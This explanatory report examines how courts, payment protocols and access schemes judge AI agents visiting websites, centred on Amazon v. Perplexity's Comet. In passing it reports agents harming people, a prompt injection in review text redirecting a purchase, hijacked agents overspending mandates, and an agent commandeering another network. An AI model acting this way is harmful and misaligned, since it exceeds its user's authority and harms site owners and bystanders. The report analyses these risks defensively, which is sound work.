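The site could also run an experiment by letting one of the accounts win and watching the other nineteen. An agent working for a family of four would have a reason to withdraw the rest, while a tout's agent would have a reason to keep trying. But the site would have to give up four tickets to run the test, and a tout could defeat it by sending twenty agents, each instructed to get four tickets.

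## How does the law judge automated access?

American courts have mostly judged automated visits without determining what anyone intended, even though they can obtain much of the evidence that the ticket site lacks. They can order an operator to hand over logs, question a user under oath and take months to decide. Some legal rules depend on the visitor's purpose, but more depend on whether the visitor had permission, or on a particular act such as getting around a purchase limit. In the leading case about an AI agent, the judges first had to decide who the visitor was.

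### Whose permission counts under the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main American law against hacking. It now covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and the owner of a computer can sue. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the owner must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

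In the Act, "intentionally" refers to gaining access, so someone who means to enter a system without permission can break it without meaning to steal or damage anything. The main question is therefore permission, but the Act doesn't define authorisation, so the courts have had to work out whose permission counts.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the site owner's refusal overrode its users' permission. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send promotional messages. Facebook told the company in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after Facebook's letter. The judges compared Power to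 a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let him in even though the friend agreed to the visit.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether people exceed their authorised access when they use it for a bad purpose. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login and was entitled to search the database, though not for that reason. The court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a bad purpose doesn't make it a violation to go through an open gate. The court warned that the government's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have made criminals of people who read the news on a work computer.

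hiQ Labs copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and used them to sell employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn had told it to stop, but in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data probably wasn't access "without authorization".

hiQ still lost in the end. When the case returned to the lower court, the judge found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction. So a price scraper that reads public pages has little to fear from the hacking law, at least in the Ninth Circuit, but may be in trouble if its operator has agreed to terms that forbid scraping. Neither outcome depends on whether the operator is a rival shop or a statistician.

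### Comet goes shopping

An agent that logs in to its user's account raises the same question as *Power Ventures*, because the user has agreed to the access but the site may not have. Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, and made it free to everyone in October. Comet looks and works much like Chrome, but has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can enter a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders.

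Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, tried to block the Assistant, and sent a formal demand on 31 October. It sued four days later under the CFAA and a similar California law.

Much of Amazon's complaint was about disclosure. According to PPC Land (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, so that it looked like a customer and Amazon couldn't easily block it. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was commercial, since agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with" (quoted in Brittain, *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*). Amazon's allegation and Perplexity's explanation of its motive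 could both be true.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can make before trial if the claimant is likely to win. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Relying on *Power Ventures*, she concluded that Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' consent. She barred Comet's agents from the password-protected parts of the site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained there.

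Amazon met the $5,000 requirement by counting the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The requirement therefore rules out few claims, because almost any large site that tries to block an agent will spend that much. A site owner could meet it without showing that the agent had harmed any customers.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the order the following week (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and heard the appeal in June. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter the protected pages belonged to the user, who had given the Assistant its task. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then went in. This would make the case very similar to that of the safe deposit box.

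### Why the route of the requests decided the case

On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously rejected that view and cancelled the injunction. They held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity probably had not accessed them, so the judges did not have to decide whether it had permission.

They reached this answer by following the requests. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, sets out the technical account, which the judges took largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. When somebody asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon:

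1. The browser, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next, such as which button to click, and tell the Assistant.
4. The Assistant performs the step in the browser, which sends Amazon the next request.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer. Following *Van Buren*, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions isn't entry. The Assistant couldn't be the one entering either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

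That meant Hinderaker's question no longer needed an answer. EFF points out that the difficult arguments about AI "intent" turned out to be irrelevant. Perplexity's use of Chrome's user-agent string, though central to the dispute, made no difference either. A truthful string might have let Amazon block the Assistant, but it wouldn't have changed whose computer sent the requests.

However, calling the Assistant a tool doesn't by itself show whose tool it is. A court might hesitate to find that Perplexity hasn't accessed a site if its software chose that site. Amazon made roughly this point when it asked for a rehearing. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through the protected pages. In Amazon's view, the user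 "never chose to visit the Amazon store".

This is a good objection because an agent, unlike the Safari address-filling feature to which Perplexity compared it, chooses its own steps. The objection is weaker when the user has saved an Amazon password in the browser and expects the Assistant to use it. But if the user had no idea which shop the agent would visit, it is odd to say that the user intentionally accessed that shop. If Perplexity didn't access it either, then perhaps nobody did so intentionally, and nobody is legally responsible.

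The judges also had a reason to read the Act narrowly in that it is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in such a statute in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that if Perplexity's access were unlawful, its users might be criminally liable for helping. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using a browser.

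Their own reading also puts users at some risk, because it treats users as the ones who enter Amazon's computers. *Van Buren* should protect most users from a hacking claim, since a customer with a valid account is authorized to access those computers. The ruling doesn't protect them from a claim that they broke the site's terms.

Amazon also failed to show serious harm. It said that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant because they had chosen to use it. They found the evidence of security risks limited. They added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent ...". The claim under California's law failed along with the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

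### An agent on somebody else's computer

The ruling might not protect a hosted agent. An agent in the boots customer's own browser contacts the shop from her laptop, while the one at agent.example contacts it from the company's servers. The order and any harm to the shop are the same either way, but Cooley warns that direct contact between the company's servers and the site could support a finding that the company itself gained access. Closer control by the company over what its agent does could also support that finding.

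The test is easy for a court to apply because engineers can establish where a request came from. But a request's origin has little to do with whether the agent is harmful. The test also gives developers a legal reason to run agents on their users' own computers, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their tools visit. Agents that run on users' computers may be the slowest to start signing their requests, so a ruling that protects shoppers may make disclosure less common.

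The judges tried to limit how broadly others could read their decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They didn't rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had proved its losses, or whether other kinds of claim would succeed. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, they decided only what Amazon was likely to be able to prove.

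Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, compares the ruling with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. He calls the facts of that case murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own IP addresses. Under the new reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Or perhaps a developer becomes responsible once it has helped its users enough, and it could take a separate lawsuit over each new product to settle how much help is enough.

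### Back to the terms of service

On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Because the August ruling depended on what those servers did, the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

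Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who used Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

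Constantin says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had left this route open, saying in a footnote that its ruling didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. One advantage of contract law for the site owner is that nobody has to decide what "access" means, because the terms can forbid customers to use agents.

The customer agreed to those terms, but the agent's developer may not have. LinkedIn could enforce its agreement against hiQ, the company doing the scraping. Amazon would be in a stranger position if its only clear contract claim were against its own customers. It could try to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms, or had wrongfully induced customers to break them, but it would then have to prove more than a breach.

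Goldman warns that if a clause in a website's terms is enough to bar automated access, people may have to check whether each site allows the software they use, and owners will claim more control than they need. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes, since Amazon had made them clear. Courts enforce plenty of contract terms without asking whether the owner had a good reason for them.

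A broad power to refuse access would also affect people who don't want to buy or sell anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the August ruling as a win for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. The Consumer Reports bot that checks a shop's prices would benefit most from *hiQ*, since it reads public pages. Consumer Reports could still breach a term that forbids automated visits, if a court found that it had agreed to one.

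### A law against getting round the controls

In the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, Congress made it illegal to bypass a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its queue in order. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also prohibits people from reselling the tickets if they took part in bypassing the control, or knew or should have known that somebody had.

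The Act relies on the limit the seller has posted and the control that enforces it, so unlike OWASP's definition of scalping, it doesn't require anyone to decide what is fair. Despite the law's title, its main prohibition doesn't mention bots, so a person who got around the control by hand would also be breaking the law. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act alongside the states, sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. It alleged that the broker had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six.

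The agent that opened twenty accounts to get four tickets is easier to judge under this law than under any definition of intention. Suppose the site tied each account to a phone number to enforce its limit, and the agent rented twenty numbers. The agent has got round a control, and the ban doesn't depend on whether it was buying for a family or a tout. If the one-entry rule appeared only in the site's terms, with nothing to enforce it, the agent may have broken those terms but probably not the Act.

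This approach treats a careless parent like a professional tout, a drawback that seems tolerable for tickets because other fans lose the same seats either way. To collect a civil penalty, the FTC must also show that the offender knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful, which may help a parent whose agent rented the numbers without asking. The Act applies to a "person", so a court would still have to decide whether the parent, the operator or the developer had got round the control.

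Purpose matters a little even here. The Act exempts software that people use to investigate violations. It also exempts research into flaws in the ticket seller's controls, if the research is done to advance computer security.

### A policy that depends on good faith

The US Justice Department went much further towards judging purpose in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve the safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from owners doesn't count as good faith.

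Two people could run the same scan on the same website, and under this policy prosecutors should charge one and not the other. Prosecutors can try to tell the two apart because they act after the event and can collect evidence that websites don't have. They can read messages, follow payments and find out whether the researcher reported the flaw or sold it. The department also warned that calling something research wouldn't protect people who acted in bad faith.

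The policy's definition also covers conduct. A prosecutor can see whether a researcher copied one record to prove a flaw or downloaded the whole database, without guessing at motives. But an agent may act in ways its user did not intend. A sincere researcher might tell an agent to look for flaws and find that it had deleted somebody's account. The researcher's aim would meet the policy, but a prosecutor could doubt that anyone had designed the work to avoid harm.

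The policy gives researchers limited protection. Federal prosecutors can consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, but it doesn't change the Act. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, and a website's owner can still sue. The policy offers leniency to people who lacked permission, so it doesn't help an owner decide whether to let a scanner in.

### The British approach

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends mainly on permission, but the defendant's state of mind matters more. Under section 1, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. A harmful purpose isn't necessary, but it can make the offence more serious. Section 2 sets a heavier penalty for anyone who does this in order to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud.

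Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, gave £30 to a website collecting for victims of the Asian tsunami, then worried that it was a fraud and altered a web address to test it. The site was genuine. In 2005 a judge accepted that Cuthbert had meant no harm but convicted him, with regret, because he knew he had no permission for the test. He had to pay a £400 fine and £600 in costs. Under the American policy of 2022, a prosecutor might well have declined to charge him.

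The British wording might also lead to a different result for Comet. The offence is to cause "a computer" to perform a function, and that computer can be the user's own laptop. A prosecutor could argue that Perplexity's servers did this each time they sent the Assistant instructions on where to click, and that Amazon's letters had removed any doubt about permission. The route of the requests would matter much less. But the court would have to decide whether a customer is entitled to consent to an agent's use of her account, the question from *Power Ventures* that the Ninth Circuit avoided in August.

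### What courts have been able to apply to agents

So far, judges have made the most progress on questions they could answer from documents and network diagrams. Chesney used Amazon's letters to decide whether it had given permission, and the Ninth Circuit used the route of the requests to decide who had entered Amazon's computers. They reached different results, but neither had to determine the purpose of a shopper, Perplexity or the Assistant. One preliminary ruling from one appeals court is weak evidence of how other courts will rule, but it fits the way *Van Buren* and *hiQ* had already narrowed the Act.

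Intent still matters under these laws, however. Shumaker, another law firm, points out that when a statute depends on what a person "knows" or "intends," courts may have to decide whose state of mind to attach to an agent's actions. Judges could avoid that question with Comet because a user had at least asked it to shop.

It would be harder to avoid in a case like Anthropic's security tests. The organisations that Claude broke into hadn't given permission, and a court could easily establish that. But the CFAA also requires somebody to have accessed their computers intentionally. The testers had meant to attack a fictional company, and if the Ninth Circuit is right about tools, the model can't count as somebody.

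## What tests could do the work that intent cannot?

A shop that has to accept or refuse an order can't wait for a court to decide what anybody intended. It could instead use four tests that don't require guessing at anyone's purpose: whether the right people have permitted the visit, whether somebody will take responsibility for it, how much damage it could do, and how the visitor has behaved before. Companies have begun to build parts of all four tests.

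### Permission that a site can check

When the boots customer's agent logs in with her password, the shop's records show only the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead. The agent would present a token, which is a short signed file that names both the user who gave permission and the agent that received it.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building such tokens on two widely used login standards. OAuth 2.0 already lets somebody allow a calendar service to read their bookings from an airline's site, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. For the boots customer, the process would go roughly like this:

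1. She logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token describing her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets a token of its own, which can also list its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent shows the tokens to the shop, which checks them with the provider.

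The shop then knows that this customer sent this agent to buy boots before six o'clock. It doesn't know why she wants them, but it doesn't need to.

Writing the limits is the hard part. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "buy boots", from limits on resources, such as one account, one card and three websites. Ordinary code can enforce a resource limit exactly, even after an attacker has fooled the language model. Task limits are vaguer, because a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different places. South and colleagues propose having a language model translate the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to approve.

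They admit that she might miss a mistake in the translation, and that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. A prompt injection could also produce rules that allow more than she wanted. And the identity provider could track her agent from site to site, a loss of privacy that shoppers don't suffer when they type in a password.

Limits also have to keep working as a job changes. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one system that records a session's history and budget so that it can refuse prohibited combinations of actions. This might catch a harmful task that somebody split into harmless parts, but only if all the parts ran through the same system.

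### A mandate to buy boots

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies delegation to purchases. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the signed permission a mandate and covers purchases made while the user is away. For example, the user might want an agent to buy size 6 walking boots for no more than £100.

1. Her agent turns the request into a list of limits.
2. A separate screen shows her the limits, and she signs them. The screen has to run on ordinary code, because a language model might misstate what she is signing. The result is an "open" mandate, which contains the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it.
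3. The agent finds some boots, and the shop signs a record of the exact basket.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket. A hash of the shop's record ties the two together.
5. The company that supplies her card details checks the payment against her limits, and the shop checks the basket. Each purchase also produces receipts.

This deals with a case that none of the three old criteria could handle. If hidden text in a review told the agent to buy a gift card, the basket wouldn't match the mandate, and the shop's code would reject it without anybody having to detect the hidden text. But the check only catches orders that break the mandate's limits. A customer who had signed for "anything under £100" would still lose the money, and if a hijacked agent chose a leaky pair in size 6, the order would still be valid.

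AP2 also relies on the agent to obey a rule against reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, even though it warns that the agent is a potential attacker. An agent that broke the rule could use a £100 mandate at three shops at once and spend £300. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 to prevent this. It also proposes a separate protocol, which sets aside part of the user's spending limit before issuing a credential for each purchase.

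Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has a simpler job, which Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes as helping shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that developers register their agents with Visa, which publishes the agents' keys. The agents then sign their requests using Web Bot Auth, to which the protocol adds a tag and a code. The tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the code changes with every request so that Cloudflare can reject a copy of an earlier one. The payment network can also link the agent to a cardholder.

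The shop still decides whether to deal with the agent. However, Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot protection. That would be convenient for shops, but they can't tell from an agent's registration whether somebody has since hijacked it.

The payment companies call some of this "intent". Visa's "Agent Intent" is a signed indication that a trusted agent is there to look up or buy a product. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Mastercard's "Verifiable Intent", a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Both are useful, but they record permission rather than purpose, so a tout who plans to resell four concert tickets could still produce a flawless record of his intent to buy them.

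### When the user says yes and the site says no

A user can give an agent only the authority she has herself. The boots customer controls her account, her card and her own data, so her permission determines what the agent may do with those. The shop controls its servers and stock, and she can't waive its rules about them. An agent that logs in and buys something therefore needs permission from both, and a refusal by either should normally stop it.

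That rule gives the site owner a veto, which is harder to defend in some cases than in others. Anyone may read a public page without asking, so an owner who objects only to the reader's choice of software has a weaker case than one who objects to purchases. The veto is harder still to defend if a disabled customer can't use the site without an agent. Delegation credentials prove only that the user agreed, and somebody else, such as a court, has to decide whether her agreement was enough.

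South and colleagues suggest a way to reduce these disputes. A site's robots.txt could direct agents to an area built for them, where they would show their credentials, while scrapers stayed out altogether. A shop worried about the load on its pages might be happy to sell boots that way. This arrangement wouldn't help if the shop objected that agents don't look at advertisements.

The credential is useful even to a shop that refuses the agent, because the shop knows it is turning away a customer's software and probably not a thief. It can message the customer instead of locking her account.

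### Somebody who answers for the agent

The matplotlib incident shows why accountability might matter more than permission. When the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he had nobody to contact, and its anonymous operator left it running for another six days. A registered operator might have stopped it the same afternoon, whatever their original intent.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a starting point. If a shop reasonably believes that someone's representative has authority to buy, the person represented may have to honour the purchase even if she never gave that authority. South and colleagues cite a case in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. By the same reasoning, the boots customer might have to pay for a pair her agent ordered in the wrong size. But if the shop had seen a mandate for size 6, it could hardly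 claim to have believed that the customer had authorised size 9.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and economics to identify what can go wrong between a user and an agent. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, but doesn't say which platforms are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may hand work to other agents. Employers deal with such gaps by rewarding, monitoring and disciplining employees. Kolt argues that these methods might fail with agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

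Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think this takes the comparison with people too far. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for software that prevents them. They rely largely on APIs, the defined channels through which one program makes requests of another. If a shop's API for agents has no command for buying gift cards, an agent that uses it can't buy one, however confused it is. This is a stronger guarantee than any threat of punishment, but it doesn't cover an agent that clicks through the shop's ordinary pages in Chrome, as the boots agent does.

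Desai and Riedl also find a duty of loyalty in agency law, which current AI engineering lacks. If an agent recommended a pair of boots because the manufacturer had paid its developer, it would be failing the customer even while obeying her limits.

### A company run by agents

Finding the responsible person gets harder when agents create and hire other agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI model improve a slow internet connection. The model makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent approved the plan or whose agent it was.

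Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human, much as banks have to identify their customers. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart, so that the law can penalize the one that caused the harm.

Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action in its name would need a digital certificate, and its managing agent could give subordinate agents narrower permissions. Anyone harmed could trace the certificate to the A-corp and then to its owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

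The argument about thick identity is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp's agents would lose both if it had to pay damages. So they should share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly should eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues' argument requires only that the agents respond to losing resources, not that they be conscious.

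That selection process could take years, and the A-corp at fault might have no money left to compensate people harmed in the meantime. Its owners wouldn't have to pay either if they couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm. A minimum level of insurance would help, but not when operators never register, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough. A legal duty to register could reach the hobbyist behind the matplotlib agent, but is unlikely to reach a foreign intelligence service.

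Compulsory registration would also take some anonymity away from honest people. But the site doesn't have to learn the user's name. For a purchase, it may be enough that the card network knows the name and will disclose it in a dispute. No such intermediary exists for an agent that only reads pages or writes blog posts.

### Limits for every visitor

A site owner can also restrict what any visitor can do, regardless of who the visitor is or why they came. This suits harm that no single visitor causes, such as agents reserving all 40 pairs of a shop's boots while they compare prices. Suppose four agents a minute each put a pair in their basket, and none buys or gives up early. If the shop reserves each pair for ten minutes, all 40 pairs become unavailable to anyone else. If it reserves each pair for two minutes, only eight are unavailable at a time.

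The queue that Lee and Elmore describe would limit the load from agents that the shop recognises.

Uniform limits restrict people as well as agents. Two minutes may be plenty for an agent but far too short for somebody who uses a screen reader or has to find their card. A site can allow more time on request, but then agents can request it too. Limits also do not prevent harm that takes a single ordinary action. Any sensible limit would allow one order with a stolen card, or one visit by a stalker to a running club's results page.

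Liability rules determine who pays when an agent causes harm despite the limits. Under a negligence rule, the operator pays if it failed to take reasonable care, which is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose. Under strict liability, the operator pays even if it was careful. If each task carries a 0.1% chance of causing £5,000 of damage, the expected cost is £5 a task. A strictly liable operator that earns less than £5 a task has to make the agent safer or stop, and courts don't have to decide what anyone intended or what reasonable care would have been.

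This is attractive for a company that runs millions of tasks and can buy insurance, but much harsher on a volunteer who runs a free program and could lose a house over one accident. It also requires a definition of harm that site owners can't stretch. A shop has a claim if an agent breaks its server, but not if it loses a sale to a competitor because an agent found the same boots for £10 less. Making agents pay for lost sales like that would leave customers worse off.

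### Trust that a visitor earns

Lee and Elmore's distinction between risk and trust lets a site combine what a visitor is doing now with what it has done before. A site might tolerate suspicious behavior from a known agent that would lead it to block an unknown one. Cloudflare's verified bots work this way over the long term.

This can change behaviour only if operators can tell which conduct earns access. Another of Lee and Elmore's planned measures could interfere with that. It would randomly block, challenge or admit suspected bots to prevent attackers from learning the site's defences, but it would also prevent honest operators from learning them if their agents were suspected by mistake.

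Past conduct also doesn't reliably predict how an operator's agent will behave on its next visit. An operator can behave well for a year and then sell its service to a fraudster, and a well-behaved newcomer has no record. As with the penalties for disguised agents, the threat of losing trust deters a large AI company much more than someone with a disposable account.

### Vetted users of dangerous tools

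AI companies face the same problem when someone requests attack code. They can't tell from the request whether it comes from a defender or a thief, so their models often refuse both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates. The companies have responded by vetting users.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the risk of a dual-use capability depends partly on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme now has a Blue tier for mainly defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and a Red tier for approved organisations that test systems by attacking them. Individuals can't apply for the Red tier.

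The access tier greatly affects which requests a model will complete. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an OpenAI test of how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Cyber, which requires a separate approval on top of Red.

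Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. An individual can get the lowest, Defense Access, after showing a government identity document. Red Team Access is only for organisations, and a small testing firm without an established accreditation must show, among other things, a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The highest tier covers systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

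These schemes would have made the espionage campaign harder, because the spies offered no evidence for their cover story beyond their word. A company applying for Red Team Access would have to provide documents. But a state can set up a firm or steal an employee's account, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The companies therefore also monitor approved users.

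Vetting a tester doesn't show that a particular test has permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is the applicant's own statement. OpenAI lets approved users test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Its policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Any one of these is enough, so a tester with good motives but no permission breaks the policy.

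Intent plays a small role in both schemes. Anthropic's forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier. This rule is sensible, but it only catches people who admit what they are doing.

### What intent is still for

After something has gone wrong, there is more time and evidence, and it becomes useful to separate the decisions that depend on purpose from those that don't. Compensation can often be decided without knowing the purpose. Suppose the boots customer complains about a charge of £140. Under AP2, an investigator can recompute the hash of the shop's signed basket and match it against the mandates and receipts. If the customer's mandate had a limit of £100, somebody failed to check it. If the limit was £150, she will find it hard to blame the shop. The investigator doesn't have to ask what she wanted, although AP2 doesn't set the rules for settling the dispute.

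Anthropic's testers and the spies could both owe their victims the cost of repairs, but it would be unjust to punish them equally. Doing so would also waste the harshest penalties on people who would have changed their behavior after a warning.

Intent also matters for prevention, because a careless operator may need better instructions for its agent more than a ban. When no person intended the harm, there may be nobody to punish, but the harm still needs repair and someone can still be made to pay for it. Arbel and colleagues would also take assets from the A-corp itself. This makes sense as a way to change what its agents do next, and it doesn't require proof that the agents had a guilty mind.

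### Two visitors

We can apply the four tests to two visitors that a shop might receive on the same morning. The first is the boots customer's agent, which uses her own Chrome browser, logs in with her password and doesn't declare itself. It carries no mandate, and the shop has no rule about agents. The second is a scanner that signs every request under the domain of a well-known security company. Researchers announced a flaw in the shop's software a few hours ago, and the company is checking thousands of shops, without asking them first, so that it can warn them.

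| Test | Undeclared shopping agent | Signed security scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Partly passes: the customer agreed, but the shop has no proof of it and nobody asked the shop | Fails: only the shop could permit the scan, and it hasn't |
| Accountability | Partly passes: the shop can reach the customer, but not whoever built or runs the agent | Passes: the shop can find the company and complain |
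| Harm and risk | Passes: thirty pages and one order | Depends on the method: reading a version number is harmless, but triggering the flaw could break the site |
| Graded trust | Passes by accident: the shop gives the agent credit for the customer's record | Divided: the company has a good record, but the action is risky |

The shopping agent does better on a test of authorisation, while the scanner does better on a test of accountability. If a shop admitted everyone it could hold to account, any established company could probe its systems uninvited. Requiring proof of permission would keep the scanner out, but it would also turn away a paying customer whose agent lacked the necessary file, which few agents can yet produce.

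If the shop guesses wrong about the shopping agent, it usually does little harm, because the shop can cancel the order before posting the boots. It could also ask the customer to confirm on her phone if the order looked odd. Her account and card are probably enough, and the shop need not require strict proof of delegation until orders are larger or agents commonly carry it.

The shop could lose its customer records if a guess about the scanner is wrong, and a signature doesn't reduce the damage if the test crashes the site. The scanner should be judged by whether it has the shop's permission. But attackers start looking for a new flaw at once, so a company that waits for thousands of replies will warn some shops too late. The company could reduce the delay by first checking only what a server already sends every visitor, and asking permission before it goes further.

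Either result could change without the visitor doing anything differently. If the shop posted a rule against agents, the customer's agent, whose permission had been unclear, would be breaking that rule by requesting the same thirty pages. If the shop ran a bug bounty, which invites anyone to look for flaws within stated limits and report them for a reward, the scanner could have permission to make the same requests that the shop would otherwise be right to block.
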